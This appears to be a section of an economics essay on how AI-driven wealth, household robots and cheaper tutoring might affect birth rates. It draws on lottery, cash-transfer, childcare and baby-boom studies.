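### The abundance argument

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, hopes that AI will lead people back to family life. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on How to Win When AI Changes Everything* (2025), he called the retreat of family and community a real problem for society, though he wasn't sure why it had happened. He said people with more time and resources might return to both because "family and community are two of the things that make us the happiest". He also expects governments to redistribute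 more as society gets richer, perhaps through state investment funds or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, imagines a world in which robots do almost all jobs and nearly everyone lives like a billionaire. He has "absolutely no idea" what would happen to births there. People might have so many amusements that they had even fewer children, or large families might give meaning to lives without work. Kearney and Levine emphasize changing priorities, which implies that extra money would make little difference to births.

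### Lottery winners in Sweden

Rich and poor people differ in many ways besides money, so comparing their families does not show the effect of money alone. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides who wins how much. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied about 77,000 Swedes aged 18 to 44 who had taken part in a subscription lottery, a scratch-card game or a savings scheme that paid prizes. It compared people who had the same chance of winning each amount, and used population registers to follow them for up to ten years. The table shows the effect of each million kronor won after tax (about $140,000).

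| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage within five years, if unmarried | +4.7 percentage points (a 30% rise) | Small rise, not significant |
| Divorce within two years, if married | Probably lower | Nearly doubled |
| Children born within ten years | +0.056 (a 13.6% rise) | Small rise, not significant |

A million kronor spread over 50 years at 2 per cent interest would pay about $4,500 a year, or 18 per cent of the median Swedish adult's disposable income in 2010. The 13.6 per cent increase counts only children born after the win. Players already had about 1.2 children on average, and men would have had about 0.4 more in the next ten years without the prize, so the prize raised their total by only 3 or 4 per cent. That is about 2 per cent more children for 10 per cent more income, within the range of 0.5 to 4.1 per cent found in studies of payments to families.

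Marriage and age may both help explain the difference between men and women. Winning made unmarried men, especially those with below-median incomes, more likely to marry, and Cesarini and colleagues estimate that extra years of marriage account for 20 to 40 per cent of men's additional births. The difference was largest among winners over 35, an age at which many women can no longer conceive, and was not significant among younger winners. A payment that began at 18 would reach women while they could still have children, so it might affect the sexes more equally than these prizes did.

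Divorce rose among women with low incomes, but the overall increase had faded after ten years, which suggests that the money mostly sped up divorces that would have happened anyway. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that money is worth more to a wife after a divorce than during the marriage, because wives do more of the housework and so have less time to enjoy the money. This explanation holds only if the winner keeps more than half of the prize after a divorce. Swedish law divides property equally by default, but the researchers found that many divorcing couples did not end up with equal wealth.

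### Lottery winners in the United States

Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, found that lottery winnings had no lasting effect on births. They used tax records for more than 888,000 Americans aged 25 to 44 who won at least $1,000 in a state lottery between 2000 and 2019. They compared how marriage and births changed after a win for winners of large and small prizes, then subtracted the same comparison for people who would not win until six years later. This removes any lasting difference between the two groups of winners.

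Each $100,000 in prize money raised a single winner's chance of being married a year later by 2.7 percentage points (2.4 for men and 3.0 for women), about the share of single people who marry in a normal year. The total effect levelled off at 8.8 points for prizes above $250,000. About half of the effect remained after five years, because some of the couples had divorced and others would have married by then anyway.

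Births rose slightly in the year after a lottery win, mainly among people without children, but the increase had disappeared by the fifth year. Bulman and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than 0.01 children per $100,000 over those five years. Total births rose only after prizes above a million dollars, and that result was only marginally significant. Winners who had a child sooner than they otherwise would have were much less likely than other new parents to be working or studying afterwards, so they seem to have used the money to stay at home with the baby.

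The Swedish result for men is equivalent to 0.04 children per $100,000. Even if the effect on Swedish women were zero, the average for both sexes would be about 0.02, twice the American limit. The Swedish study followed people for twice as long, and Sweden's parental leave and childcare may make it easier for people with more money to have more children. Cesarini and colleagues combined their estimates with those of earlier lottery studies and found strong evidence that windfalls increase births. The American result is therefore unusual, but the study included far more winners of substantial prizes than most.

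In studies of the job market, men marry more when their prospects improve, while women marry no more or even less. The American lottery prizes increased marriage about equally for both sexes. Bulman and colleagues infer that higher wages affect women differently because they also change the value of women's time, which a prize does not. Income from AI that did not depend on work might therefore encourage women to marry more than a pay rise would. It might also allow some wives to leave their marriages. Divorce rose in states where judges could let the winner keep more of the prize, but not in states that require an equal split. Under a universal payment, each spouse would keep their own payment after a divorce.

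### Alaska's dividend

Alaska runs the best-known scheme of the kind Altman describes. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

Nishant Yonzan, Laxman Timilsina and Inas Rashad Kelly (2020) compared births in Alaska with births in other states before and after the dividend began, and found that it raised births and shortened the gaps between them. Sarah Cowan and Kiara Douds (2022) used year-to-year changes in the dividend and found more births one and two years after larger payments, mostly among disadvantaged women. Shorter gaps and quick responses could both mean that people had children earlier, without having more in the end.

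Alaska pays the dividend to children as well as adults, so at $1,500 a year a child would bring the household about $27,000 over 18 years. This makes it partly a child allowance, and it should raise births more than a payment to adults alone. The first payments came during an oil boom that drew in workers and raised incomes, so a comparison with other states may overstate the dividend's effect. Alaska's total fertility rate is higher than the national rate, but four decades of dividends have not kept it at replacement level.

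### Baby bonuses and child allowances

Payments for having a child make each child cheaper, so they should raise births more than unconditional money does. In the earlier illustration, a couple with a total income of 100 have two children who cost 15 each. If the government gives them 1, they have 2.02 children on average. If it spends about the same amount by paying 0.5 for each child, they have 2.07, an increase about three times as large.

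Spain's baby bonus shows how such payments affect the timing of births. The government began paying 2,500 euros for each birth in 2007, announced in 2010 that it would stop, and did so at the end of that year. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová (2023) followed monthly births and abortions in 50 provinces. Births rose by 3 per cent after the bonus began. They rose temporarily by 4 per cent just before it ended, as fewer pregnant women had abortions, and fell by 6 per cent afterwards. Because the bonus lasted only three years, we can't tell how many of the women who responded to it would eventually have had the same number of children without it.

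Quebec paid families up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a birth between 1988 and 1997, with the largest sums for third and later children. Kevin Milligan estimated that this raised births among eligible families by about 12 per cent on average, and by 25 per cent among those who could receive the maximum. Daniel Parent and Ling Wang (2007) followed women who had benefited from an increase in Quebec's family allowances in the 1970s. They found a strong response at first but a much weaker one over the women's lifetimes, which means many of the births had only come earlier.

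Poland has tried a larger and more lasting payment. In 2016 it began paying parents 500 zloty a month (roughly $125) for each second or later child, and in 2019 it extended the payments to first children. The total fertility rate rose from 1.29 in 2015 to 1.45 in 2017, then fell to 1.26 by 2022. Nobody knows how far the rate would have fallen without the payments, but they did not produce a lasting rise.

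### House prices

Rising house prices enrich owners without work, but make homes more expensive for people hoping to buy. Michael Lovenheim and Kevin Mumford (2013) estimated that a $100,000 increase in the value of an American family's home raised its chance of having a child by 16 to 18 per cent. They found no clear change among renters in the same areas.

Lisa Dettling and Melissa Kearney (2014) compared American metropolitan areas where house prices rose at different rates. A $10,000 increase in prices raised births among owners by 5 per cent and lowered them among non-owners by 2.4 per cent. At the average rate of home ownership, births rose by 0.8 per cent overall. On these figures, the two effects would cancel out if owners made up about a third of the population. If AI pushed up house prices where most young adults rent, births could fall even as the country's total wealth grew.

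Dettling and Kearney's estimate of the effect on owners is about three times as large per dollar as the other study's, partly because they compare whole areas, where high prices often accompany good jobs. Both studies draw on years when American banks readily lent against the value of a home. An owner who can't borrow has to sell to spend the gain, and would then pay the higher price for the next home.

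### Which of these resemble a payment to everyone for life

| Source of money | Does it last? | Who gets it? | Does it depend on children? | Change in births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish prizes | Some pay monthly for 10 to 50 years | A few winners | No | Up for men, unclear for women |
| American prizes | Mostly paid once | A few winners | No | Earlier births, no clear rise in the total |
| Alaska's dividend | Yes, though the amount varies | Nearly all residents | Each child receives one | Up, partly through timing |
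| House-price gains | Until prices fall | Owners only | No | Up for owners, flat or down for others |
| Baby bonuses | Paid once | New parents | Yes | Small rise, partly through timing |

The Swedish monthly lottery prizes are the closest match to a permanent income. They pay 10,000 to 50,000 kronor a month (about $1,400 to $7,000) and provide about a third of the variation that Cesarini and colleagues use. Their earlier work on the same lotteries found little sign that people respond differently to monthly prizes and lump sums. Alaska's dividend is the closest match to a universal payment, but it is too small to let most people stop working. None of these cases is a large payment that everyone receives for life. They also leave wages mostly unchanged, so they can't show what would happen if payments replaced wages lost to AI. In the formula, the loss of wages would raise births further.

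### Why abundance for everyone may do less than a private windfall

A lottery winner's prize does not affect prices, but if everyone became richer at once, the prices of things AI can't produce more of would rise.

Suppose a town has 100 three-bedroom homes and 200 couples who would each have another child if they lived in one. A couple that wins the lottery can outbid someone else and have the child. If all 200 couples receive the same sum, they bid against one another and the price rises, but there are still only 100 three-bedroom homes. Births rise only if someone builds more of these homes, which depends on land and planning rules as well as cheaper construction.

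Altman expects this problem to last. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he predicted that AI would make food and healthcare cheaper but said that housing "just looks super hard". Seafront homes would stay scarce even in Sumner's world of billionaires. Altman also expects status goods to become more expensive, and in the earlier interview he called people's desire to compete for status "pretty limitless".

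Status can affect births through marriage as well as through prices. Bulman and colleagues think that a lottery prize makes the winner more attractive to potential partners. A payment to everyone would leave people's relative positions much as they were, and couples who wait until they can live as well as those around them would be no closer to doing so. But some obstacles depend on absolute sums, such as a deposit on a flat or the cost of a few months without pay. The American prizes raised marriage most among people with no savings, and the gains levelled off above $250,000. A universal payment could therefore help many poorer couples marry and have a first child sooner, while doing less for people who already have money.

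AI's effect on the price of personal services is less certain. Nannies, tutors and carers sell their time, so their wages tend to rise as other jobs pay more, and families who rely on them would lose part of the benefit of a higher income. But if AI put many office workers out of work, more people might compete for care jobs and the price of care could fall.

### Models of AI in which couples choose how many children to have

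Many economic models of AI and ageing can't test the abundance argument, because they don't let couples choose their family size. *The Global Transition*, for example, models AI and population across the world's regions but takes its birth rates from UN projections.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, by James Wabenga Yango, does let couples choose. In the earlier discussion of jobs, AI raised both wages and births slightly in this model unless firms could replace workers very easily. The formula for the number of children shows why the effect is so small:

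n = (w + d) / [κw(2 + βγ)]

Here w is the full-time wage, d is the dividends workers receive from owning firms, and κ is the share of a household's time that one child takes. β is the weight people give their future, and γ is their chance of surviving into retirement. Raising children takes time but no money in the model, so dividing the numerator and denominator by w shows that wages affect births only through the ratio d/w. Births therefore rise only when dividends grow faster than wages, although the paper attributes the increase to higher wages.

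The paper's settings imply that dividends are about 13 per cent of the full-time wage. In its calculations, 10 per cent more AI capital raises output by 1.38 per cent and wages by 0.35 per cent. If dividends grow as fast as output, the formula implies that the average number of children per family rises from 2 to about 2.002. By the same logic, births would also rise if AI cut wages while dividends held up. They would fall only if dividends shrank faster than wages.

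The result depends on all workers owning a share of the firms. In practice, older and richer people own most shares, so young couples would gain little unless governments redistributed the profits. The model also leaves out the search for a partner and the costs of children, including schooling and housing, so scarce land cannot limit births in the model.

Yango chose κ so that the number of children equals 2 at the start, rather than fitting the model to data on births. In the model's equations each household then produces two new households, so the working population doubles every generation, even though the paper is about below-replacement birth rates.

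In this model, longer lives affect the number of children more than AI does. People who expect to live longer save more for retirement and spend less on children. If wages and dividends stay the same, raising the chance of surviving into retirement from 93 to 100 per cent lowers the number of children from 2 to about 1.95. The model treats longevity as separate from AI, but AI that improved medicine could also lengthen lives.

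Miyake (2025), in *Algorithm Impact on Fertility and R&D Sector*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion with a formula much like the one for family size:

N = γC / (E + ψW)

In this formula, N is the number of children, C is the household's consumption, E is spending on each child's education, ψ is the time each child takes, W is the wage and γ is the weight that parents place on children. Miyake assumes that AI reduces both ψ and E, so each child takes less time and money and couples have more children. The paper doesn't estimate either reduction or use any data on births. Its introduction suggests that AI helps explain why births have fallen in rich countries, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion.

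In Miyake's formula, the number of children stays the same if consumption, wages and education costs all double. The predicted rise in births therefore depends on AI saving parents time or making education cheaper, rather than on making them richer.

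## Housework and childcare

In Miyake's formula, as in the simpler one for family size, couples have more children when each child takes less of their time. Household appliances offer a historical test of this, because they took over much of the washing, cooking and cleaning in rich countries during the twentieth century.

### Appliances and the baby boom

The American birth rate fell for more than a century and then rose for two decades. *Maternal health and the baby boom* (Albanesi and Olivetti, 2014) reports that women born in 1908 had 2.27 children on average, women born in 1932 had 3.21, and women born in 1949 had 1.74.

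In *The Baby Boom and Baby Bust* (2005), Greenwood, Seshadri and Vandenbroucke suggest that the baby boom happened because washing machines, refrigerators and frozen food cut the time each child took. In their model, rising wages make parents' time more valuable, which causes the long decline in births, and a burst of progress in household technology interrupts it. The popular explanation is that couples were making up for births they had put off during the Depression and the Second World War, but they point out that postponement can't explain a rise in lifetime births, and that neutral Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland had booms too.

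A small burst was enough to reproduce the rise in births. Productivity at home had to grow only 1.2-fold between 1800 and 1990, while productivity in the rest of the economy grew about sevenfold. But the economists had no direct measure of progress in the home. They chose the size of the burst to fit the birth figures and allowed it to happen only in 1950 and 1960, so the good fit does not test the theory.

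Bailey and Collins (2009), in *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?*, tested that explanation in three ways, starting with timing. By 1940, 79 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, 44 per cent had a refrigerator and 40 to 50 per cent had a washing machine, and births had mostly fallen while these technologies spread.

They then compared about 3,000 counties between 1940 and 1960. Counties with more appliances had fewer births, and counties where appliances or electricity spread fastest had smaller baby booms. After adjustment for schooling, race, farming and other differences, the estimates were negative or close to zero. The estimate most favourable to the idea that appliances raised births implies two extra babies a year per 1,000 women, compared with about 45 for the whole boom. Women who spent their early adulthood in states with more electricity also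 had fewer children by the end of their childbearing years.

The third test concerned the Old Order Amish, who restrict modern technology on religious grounds. The census doesn't record religion, so Bailey and Collins studied women who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch at home, nearly all of whom belong to the Amish or similar groups. Pennsylvania Dutch speakers born in 1930–34 had an average of 1.24 more children than those born in 1900–09. The increase was 1.03 among farm women in the same region and 0.87 among non-farm women elsewhere.

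Greenwood and colleagues replied in *Measurement Without Theory, Once Again* (2015) that richer households bought appliances first and also had fewer children, so counties with more appliances could have fewer births even if appliances raised births in the homes that bought them. They simulated this in a version of their model and got the same negative pattern. They also noted that the Amish use washing machines driven by petrol engines and that many have gas refrigerators.

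The first point is a fair criticism of the county comparison, but the simulation also suggests that appliances might explain little of the boom. It assumes that appliances cut the time a child takes by a fifth. As the share of households with appliances grows from about 30 to 97 per cent, simulated births rise by 9 per cent, but actual births rose by 32 per cent in the 1940s alone. The reply on the Amish is weaker. Its list of Amish appliances comes from a book published in 1994, long after the boom, and its claim that the Amish boom was smaller than the national one conflicts with the census figures.

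### Safer births and infant formula

Medical progress explains the baby boom better. In 1936, about one American birth in 200 killed the mother, and by 1956 the figure was about one in 3,500. Albanesi and Olivetti compared states where this risk fell by different amounts. They found that each drop of 10 deaths per 10,000 births was associated with 0.27 more children per married woman. Deaths fell by about 40 per 10,000 births, which would account for 1.08 of the 1.45 extra children they measured, or 74 per cent.

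That is a large response to a half per cent risk of death, but childbirth also disabled about twenty women for each one it killed. In *Gender Roles and Medical Progress* (2015), Albanesi and Olivetti estimate that women lost the equivalent of 1.1 years of healthy life per pregnancy in 1930 and one month in 1960. In a model that includes this loss, the improvement explains about half of the rise in births over those years. Infant formula also helped, but mainly once pregnancy had become safer. The working time needed to buy it fell by 82 per cent between 1935 and 1960.

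The Amish accept modern medical care, so safer childbirth could explain their boom as well. Christopher Handy and Katharine Shester reach a similar result with yearly data for each state. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The microfoundations of the baby boom?* (2025), they attribute 47 to 73 per cent of the rise among white women between 1939 and 1957 to falling maternal deaths. States where childbirth became safer may have been improving in other ways that encouraged births, so these shares could be too high. Doepke, Hazan and Maoz argue in *The Baby Boom and World War II* (2015) that the boom happened because older women who had taken jobs during the war crowded younger women out of work, and the younger women had children instead. Albanesi and Olivetti object that births began to rise before the war.

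Appliances may therefore have contributed to the baby boom, but probably not much. Bailey and Collins explain why saving time need not raise births. A washing machine makes it easier to look after a child, but also to keep clothes clean, and a refrigerator makes it easier to eat well. Couples can use the time saved for a cleaner house, better food or more care for the children they already have. A technology that makes only childbearing or infant care easier, as safer childbirth and formula did, has a clearer effect on births. On this evidence, a robot that folds laundry would raise births less than one that settles babies at night.

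### Why childcare becomes more expensive

Parents can also save time by paying for childcare, but economic growth tends to raise its price relative to other things. The economist William Baumol explained this problem, known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s.

Suppose an hour's work produces either 10 units of goods or an hour of care for four toddlers. Workers can choose either job, so a carer must earn as much as a factory worker, 10 units an hour. Care for one toddler then costs 2.5 units an hour. If AI doubles factory output per hour, factory pay rises to 20 units an hour, and nurseries must match it to keep their staff. A carer can still look after only four toddlers, so the price of an hour's care for one toddler doubles to 5 units.

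An hour of childcare still costs someone on average pay a quarter of what they earn in an hour. Childcare becomes more expensive relative to phones and furniture, but not relative to average pay. It becomes harder to afford only for families whose pay grows more slowly than carers' pay.

The earlier formula gives the effect on births. For the couple who pay for care, each child costs 5 in the parents' lost earnings, 5 in care and 5 in other goods. They could earn at most 100, and they devote 30 per cent of that to children.

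| Couple's pay | Carers' pay | Cost of a child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 2.0 |
| Doubles | Doubles | 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 | 2.4 |
| Rises by half | Doubles | 7.5 + 10 + 5 = 22.5 | 2.0 |
| No change | Doubles | 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 | 1.5 |
| No change | Halves | 5 + 2.5 + 5 = 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Halves | Halves | 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 10 | 1.5 |

When the couple's pay doubles, the cost disease lowers the earlier figure of 3.0 children to 2.4, the same as for a couple who do all their own childcare.

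Care could become cheaper instead if displaced office workers competed for care jobs. Immigration has had a similar effect in the United States, where immigrants often work in childcare. Delia Furtado (2016) found that highly educated American women had more children where more immigrants arrived. But the last row of the table shows that cheaper care doesn't help a couple whose own pay has fallen as much as the carers'.

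### What cheaper or more available care has done to births

Some of the best evidence comes from Germany, where the government paid for a rapid expansion of public nurseries from the mid-2000s. In the west of the country, the share of under-threes with a place rose from about 8 per cent in 2006 to 22 per cent in 2012, and it rose much faster in some counties than in others. Stefan Bauernschuster, Timo Hener and Helmut Rainer (2016), in *Children of a (Policy) Revolution*, found that 10 percentage points more coverage raised births by about 2.8 per cent. Most of the increase came from parents having another child, not from couples simply having children earlier. The estimate implies that the whole expansion raised births by about 4 per cent, which would add 0.05 to 0.06 to a total fertility rate of 1.4.

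In an earlier study of Norway, Ronald Rindfuss, David Guilkey and colleagues (2010) estimated that increasing nursery places from none to enough for 60 per cent of pre-school children led the average woman to have 0.5 to 0.7 more children. For each 10 points of coverage, that is two to three times the German effect. Norway's expansion began in the 1970s, when many mothers were entering paid work for the first time, and other changes in the same districts may have contributed.

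Cutting the price of care that is already widely available seems to have a smaller effect on births. Sweden capped nursery fees in 2002, when nearly all small children already had a place. Eva Mörk, Anna Sjögren and Helena Svaleryd (2013) found that first births and births to larger families rose when couples learned of the cut, but second births only came earlier. The estimated effect of American childcare spending, described earlier, is similarly small.

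AI could reduce the time nursery staff spend on records, rotas and messages to parents. That would lower costs a little, but in many countries the law limits the number of toddlers per adult. The price of care would fall substantially only if governments let staff look after more children with the help of machines and parents accepted it.

### What experts expected machines to do

Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan to estimate how much time machines could save people on 17 household tasks. The experts could revise their estimates after seeing one another's answers and reasons. On average, they thought that within ten years AI could save 44 per cent of the time spent on housework and 28 per cent of the time spent on care, or 39 per cent overall. The table shows some of the tasks.

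| Task | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Taking a child somewhere | 14% | 24% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

These estimates are opinions about what is technically possible, and they varied widely. The most pessimistic expert expected a saving of 9 per cent within ten years, and the most optimistic expected 72 per cent. Researchers in companies and start-ups, who know how hard it is to turn a demonstration into a product, gave lower figures than academics or people in business. The 39 per cent figure also gives every task equal weight, however much time it takes.

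The forecast can be used to make a rough estimate of the effect on births. Suppose half of the working time a child takes from its parents goes on housework and half on care. Savings of 44 and 28 per cent would then cut the total by 36 per cent. In the original illustration, where each child takes a tenth of the couple's time, the saving is worth 3.6 per child, or 7.2 for two children, which is 9 per cent of the 80 the couple earn. The formula gives a rise from 2.0 to 2.6 children, but families respond much less to money than this. If they responded as they do to cash payments, births would rise by roughly 0.5 to 4 per cent, or 0.01 to 0.06 on the American TFR of 1.6. The gain in earnings would be smaller than assumed here, because the machines would cost money and much housework takes time from leisure rather than work.

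### Household robots in late 2026

The experts answered in 2020 and 2021, so the five years they forecast have passed. Their forecast for shopping may be close to what is technically possible, since software can plan meals and order the ingredients. They were too optimistic about physical work, because although robot vacuum cleaners are common, no machine on sale relieves a family of a third of its cooking or more than a quarter of its laundry.

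The best-known candidate is NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and says deliveries to American homes are due to start at the end of 2026. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their grip, but that it still lacks the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported in October that a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot.

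A remotely operated robot lets someone do housework without coming to the house, but it doesn't automate the work. If the operators lived in countries with lower wages, it could still make help at home cheaper, and that help would partly escape the cost disease because its price would follow wages there. However, parents would have to let a stranger see into their home through the robot's cameras, and Mielnik notes doubts about privacy.

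The subscription costs about $6,000 a year, which would pay for nearly six hours of a cleaner's time every week at $20 an hour. A cleaner can already do the whole job, so a robot would have to save a family about six hours a week to be worth its price, unless parents valued having it there at all hours.

Its rivals are further behind or less capable. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the New York company Tuesday Labs is taking deposits for Voxel, a robot priced at about $20,000 that would tidy rooms, fetch things and water plants. Deliveries will not start before 2028, and the robot still needs a major redesign. Tesla has started to produce its Optimus robot in California. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a much cheaper machine, the Nori A3, which learns tasks and which users can customise. Its maker planned to build only 100 in its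 second batch.

Robot prices and the need for operators could fall quickly. Even then, the first buyers will mostly be well-off, as they were with appliances. Simply comparing births among robot owners and other families could therefore mislead, because richer and poorer households may differ in births for other reasons, a problem Greenwood and colleagues identified.

### Looking after children

Childcare is harder to automate than housework. Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, argues in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that no robot can replace a babysitter, even though AI can solve hard mathematical problems. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier to automate than the perception and movement that a one-year-old manages easily. A toddler also moves unpredictably, and a robot's mistake could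 injure the child instead of just breaking a plate.

The childcare products that parents can already buy mostly monitor or soothe babies. Camera systems such as Nanit use AI to track a baby's sleep, and the Snoo, a motorised cot, rocks faster when a baby cries. These devices may spare parents some trips to the nursery, but they don't feed or change the baby. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to rely on home monitors of breathing and heart rate to prevent sudden infant death, because there is no evidence that they prevent it. No study appears to have measured whether any of these devices affects the decision to have another child.

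AI assistants could help more with planning. The sociologist Allison Daminger (2019) interviewed both partners in 35 American couples and divided this work into anticipating needs, finding options, deciding and checking the results. Women did more of it overall, especially the anticipating and checking. An assistant that tracked when a child needed new shoes or a vaccination, and arranged them, would take over work that falls mainly on mothers. On Goldin's theory, that should raise births more than saving fathers the same amount of time. But if the mother has to instruct the assistant and correct its mistakes, she will still be doing much of the anticipating and checking.

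Robots have advanced furthest in care for the elderly. Adserà mentions Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a seal, and a Korean device that deals with incontinence. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots there seem to have made care work easier without reducing the number of workers needed. They could still affect births if they freed middle-aged women from looking after their own parents, because many of these women would then help with grandchildren.

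Adserà leaves open whether parents would be willing to use such machines for their children. Lehdonvirta and colleagues told their experts to judge only what was technically possible, but many of those who doubted that machines could take over care gave social reasons, such as harm to the child's development or loss of privacy. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60 per cent of Europeans wanted to ban robots from the care of children, the elderly and disabled people. Few respondents had ever used a robot, so opinions may change as people get used to them. Parents may also accept a machine for tasks they would not miss, such as sterilising bottles, but not for those that are part of the reason for having a child, such as reading a bedtime story.

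### Where the saved time goes

Earlier machines did not always give housewives more free time. According to *Time Use Graphs & Tables*, Joann Vanek estimated that American housewives spent about as many hours on housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s. The historian Joel Mokyr attributes this to rising standards of cleanliness, since families with washing machines changed their clothes more often. But Stanley Lebergott, whose figures Greenwood and colleagues cite, found that time spent on housework fell by two-thirds between 1900 and 1975. Part of the difference is that housewives were a shrinking share of women.

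Parents have also raised their standards of childcare. Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas (2016) used time diaries from eleven Western countries to estimate that mothers spent 54 minutes a day on childcare in 1965 and 104 in 2012, even though families shrank. If parents used the hours a robot saved to play with their children or help them with homework, each child would take as much time as before and the formula would predict no extra births.

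Domestic work can become more equally divided without men doing more. *Gendered trends in unpaid labour by educational level in Sweden 2004–2022* finds that the gap between women's and men's domestic work narrowed only because women did less, while men's hours showed no trend. Swedish births fell during the second half of that period, so the drop in women's domestic work was not enough to keep births up. Women may have spent some of the freed time on paid work, since fewer of them worked part-time by the end of the period.

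Leisure also competes for saved time. If a couple spent an extra hour together each evening, births would rise in Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model of relationships, but not if they spent it on separate screens. Saved time is most likely to lead to another child when parents already want one but are held back by exhaustion or the mother's share of the work. It would do little for people without partners, who account for much of the fall in American births.

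## Schooling costs and competition between parents

Parents who save time on housework often spend it on the children they already have. If they save money, they may likewise spend more on tutors, courses and school fees. The effect of AI on the cost of a child therefore depends partly on how parents respond to cheaper teaching and partly on how much they think schooling will matter to their children's prospects.

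### Adding schooling to the formula

The basic formula for family size takes the goods cost of a child as given. Suppose instead that this cost consists entirely of tuition, and that parents choose how much to buy. They pay for s hours per child at a price of p an hour, so each child costs tw in lost earnings and ps in fees. With no non-wage income, the couple's budget is

c + (tw + ps)n = w

Their satisfaction is g log n + d log s + (1 − g) log c, where d measures how much weight they give to each child's schooling. As before, the last dollar must add the same satisfaction wherever they spend it, now including on tuition:

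g/[(tw + ps)n] = d/(psn) = (1 − g)/c

Spending on children and consumption add up to w, and their weights add up to 1, so each of these ratios equals 1/w. The couple therefore devote gw to children, of which dw goes on tuition. The rest, (g − d)w, is the pay they give up, which is twn. Dividing by tw gives

n = (g − d)/t

In this model, the price of tuition does not affect how many children parents have. If an AI tutor halves the price, parents buy twice as many hours. The number of children changes only if d, g or t changes.

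With the earlier values of w = 100, t = 0.10 and g = 0.3, and with d = 0.10, the couple have 2.0 children and spend 5 on each, as in the original illustration. The table shows how these results change when the couple care more or less about schooling.

| Weight on schooling, d | Children | Tuition per child |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 10 |

The result that price has no effect depends on the logarithms, which make parents spend a fixed share of their income on tuition. If parents instead wanted a fixed number of hours, such as enough to cover an exam syllabus, halving the price would cut the cost of a child from 15 to 12.5 and the couple would have 2.4 children. Miyake's prediction that AI will raise births similarly assumes that education spending will fall. If parents more than doubled the hours when the price halved, they would have fewer children.

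An AI tutor could also save parents time. If it took over enough homework help to lower t from 0.10 to 0.09, the couple would have 2.2 children.

### When rank matters

A child's prospects depend partly on what other families do, because a place at a good university goes to the applicant with the higher score. The analysis so far has left this out by assuming that parents care only about how much schooling their own child gets.

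Suppose parents value only the schooling their child has above some fraction, χ, of the average. An extra hour is then worth more to them, because it is a larger proportion of the part that counts. When all families end up buying the same amount, the effect is the same as raising d to d/(1 − χ):

n = [g − d/(1 − χ)]/t

If χ is one-third, a d of 0.10 has the effect of 0.15. Every family spends 10 per child instead of 5 and has 1.5 children instead of 2.0, yet no child moves up the ranking. Families would be better off if they all spent less, but if only one cut back, its child would fall behind.

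Comparison between families also magnifies the effect of other changes on births. If AI raised d from 0.10 to 0.12, couples who ignored other families would have 0.2 fewer children, while those who compared themselves with others would have 0.3 fewer. *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility* (Mahler, Tertilt and Yum, 2025) derives the same result in a fuller model, for technology that increases the demand for skills. It also finds that when only one group of families gets richer, another group may have fewer children as it tries to keep up. AI could therefore lower births among families whose own pay it doesn't affect.

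### The education race in South Korea

About three-quarters of South Korean schoolchildren take private lessons, many in cram schools called hagwons that stay open late into the evening. Families spend on average 9.2 per cent of their income on each child's education, although most children attend state schools. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) estimated how much competition between parents increases this spending and reduces births.

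They first tested whether families copy one another. Between 2009 and 2015, some provinces made hagwons close at 10 or 11 p.m. instead of midnight. The 10 p.m. curfew cut tutoring spending among the richest 15 per cent of families by roughly a tenth. Few children from poorer families attended that late, yet their parents spent less too. When rich families cut their spending by 10 per cent, families in the lower half of the income distribution cut the share of their budget spent on private education by about half a percentage point, from an average of 6 per cent. The estimate is no longer statistically significant when the economists control for nationwide changes in each year.

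Kim and colleagues built a model in which parents care about their child's future earning power relative to other children's, and fitted it to Korean families. When they remove this motive, couples in the model have 28 per cent more children, and childlessness in the poorest fifth falls from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Poorer couples respond most because they spend a larger share of their income on private education. The poorest fifth spend 8.4 per cent of income per child, compared with 5.1 per cent for the richest fifth.

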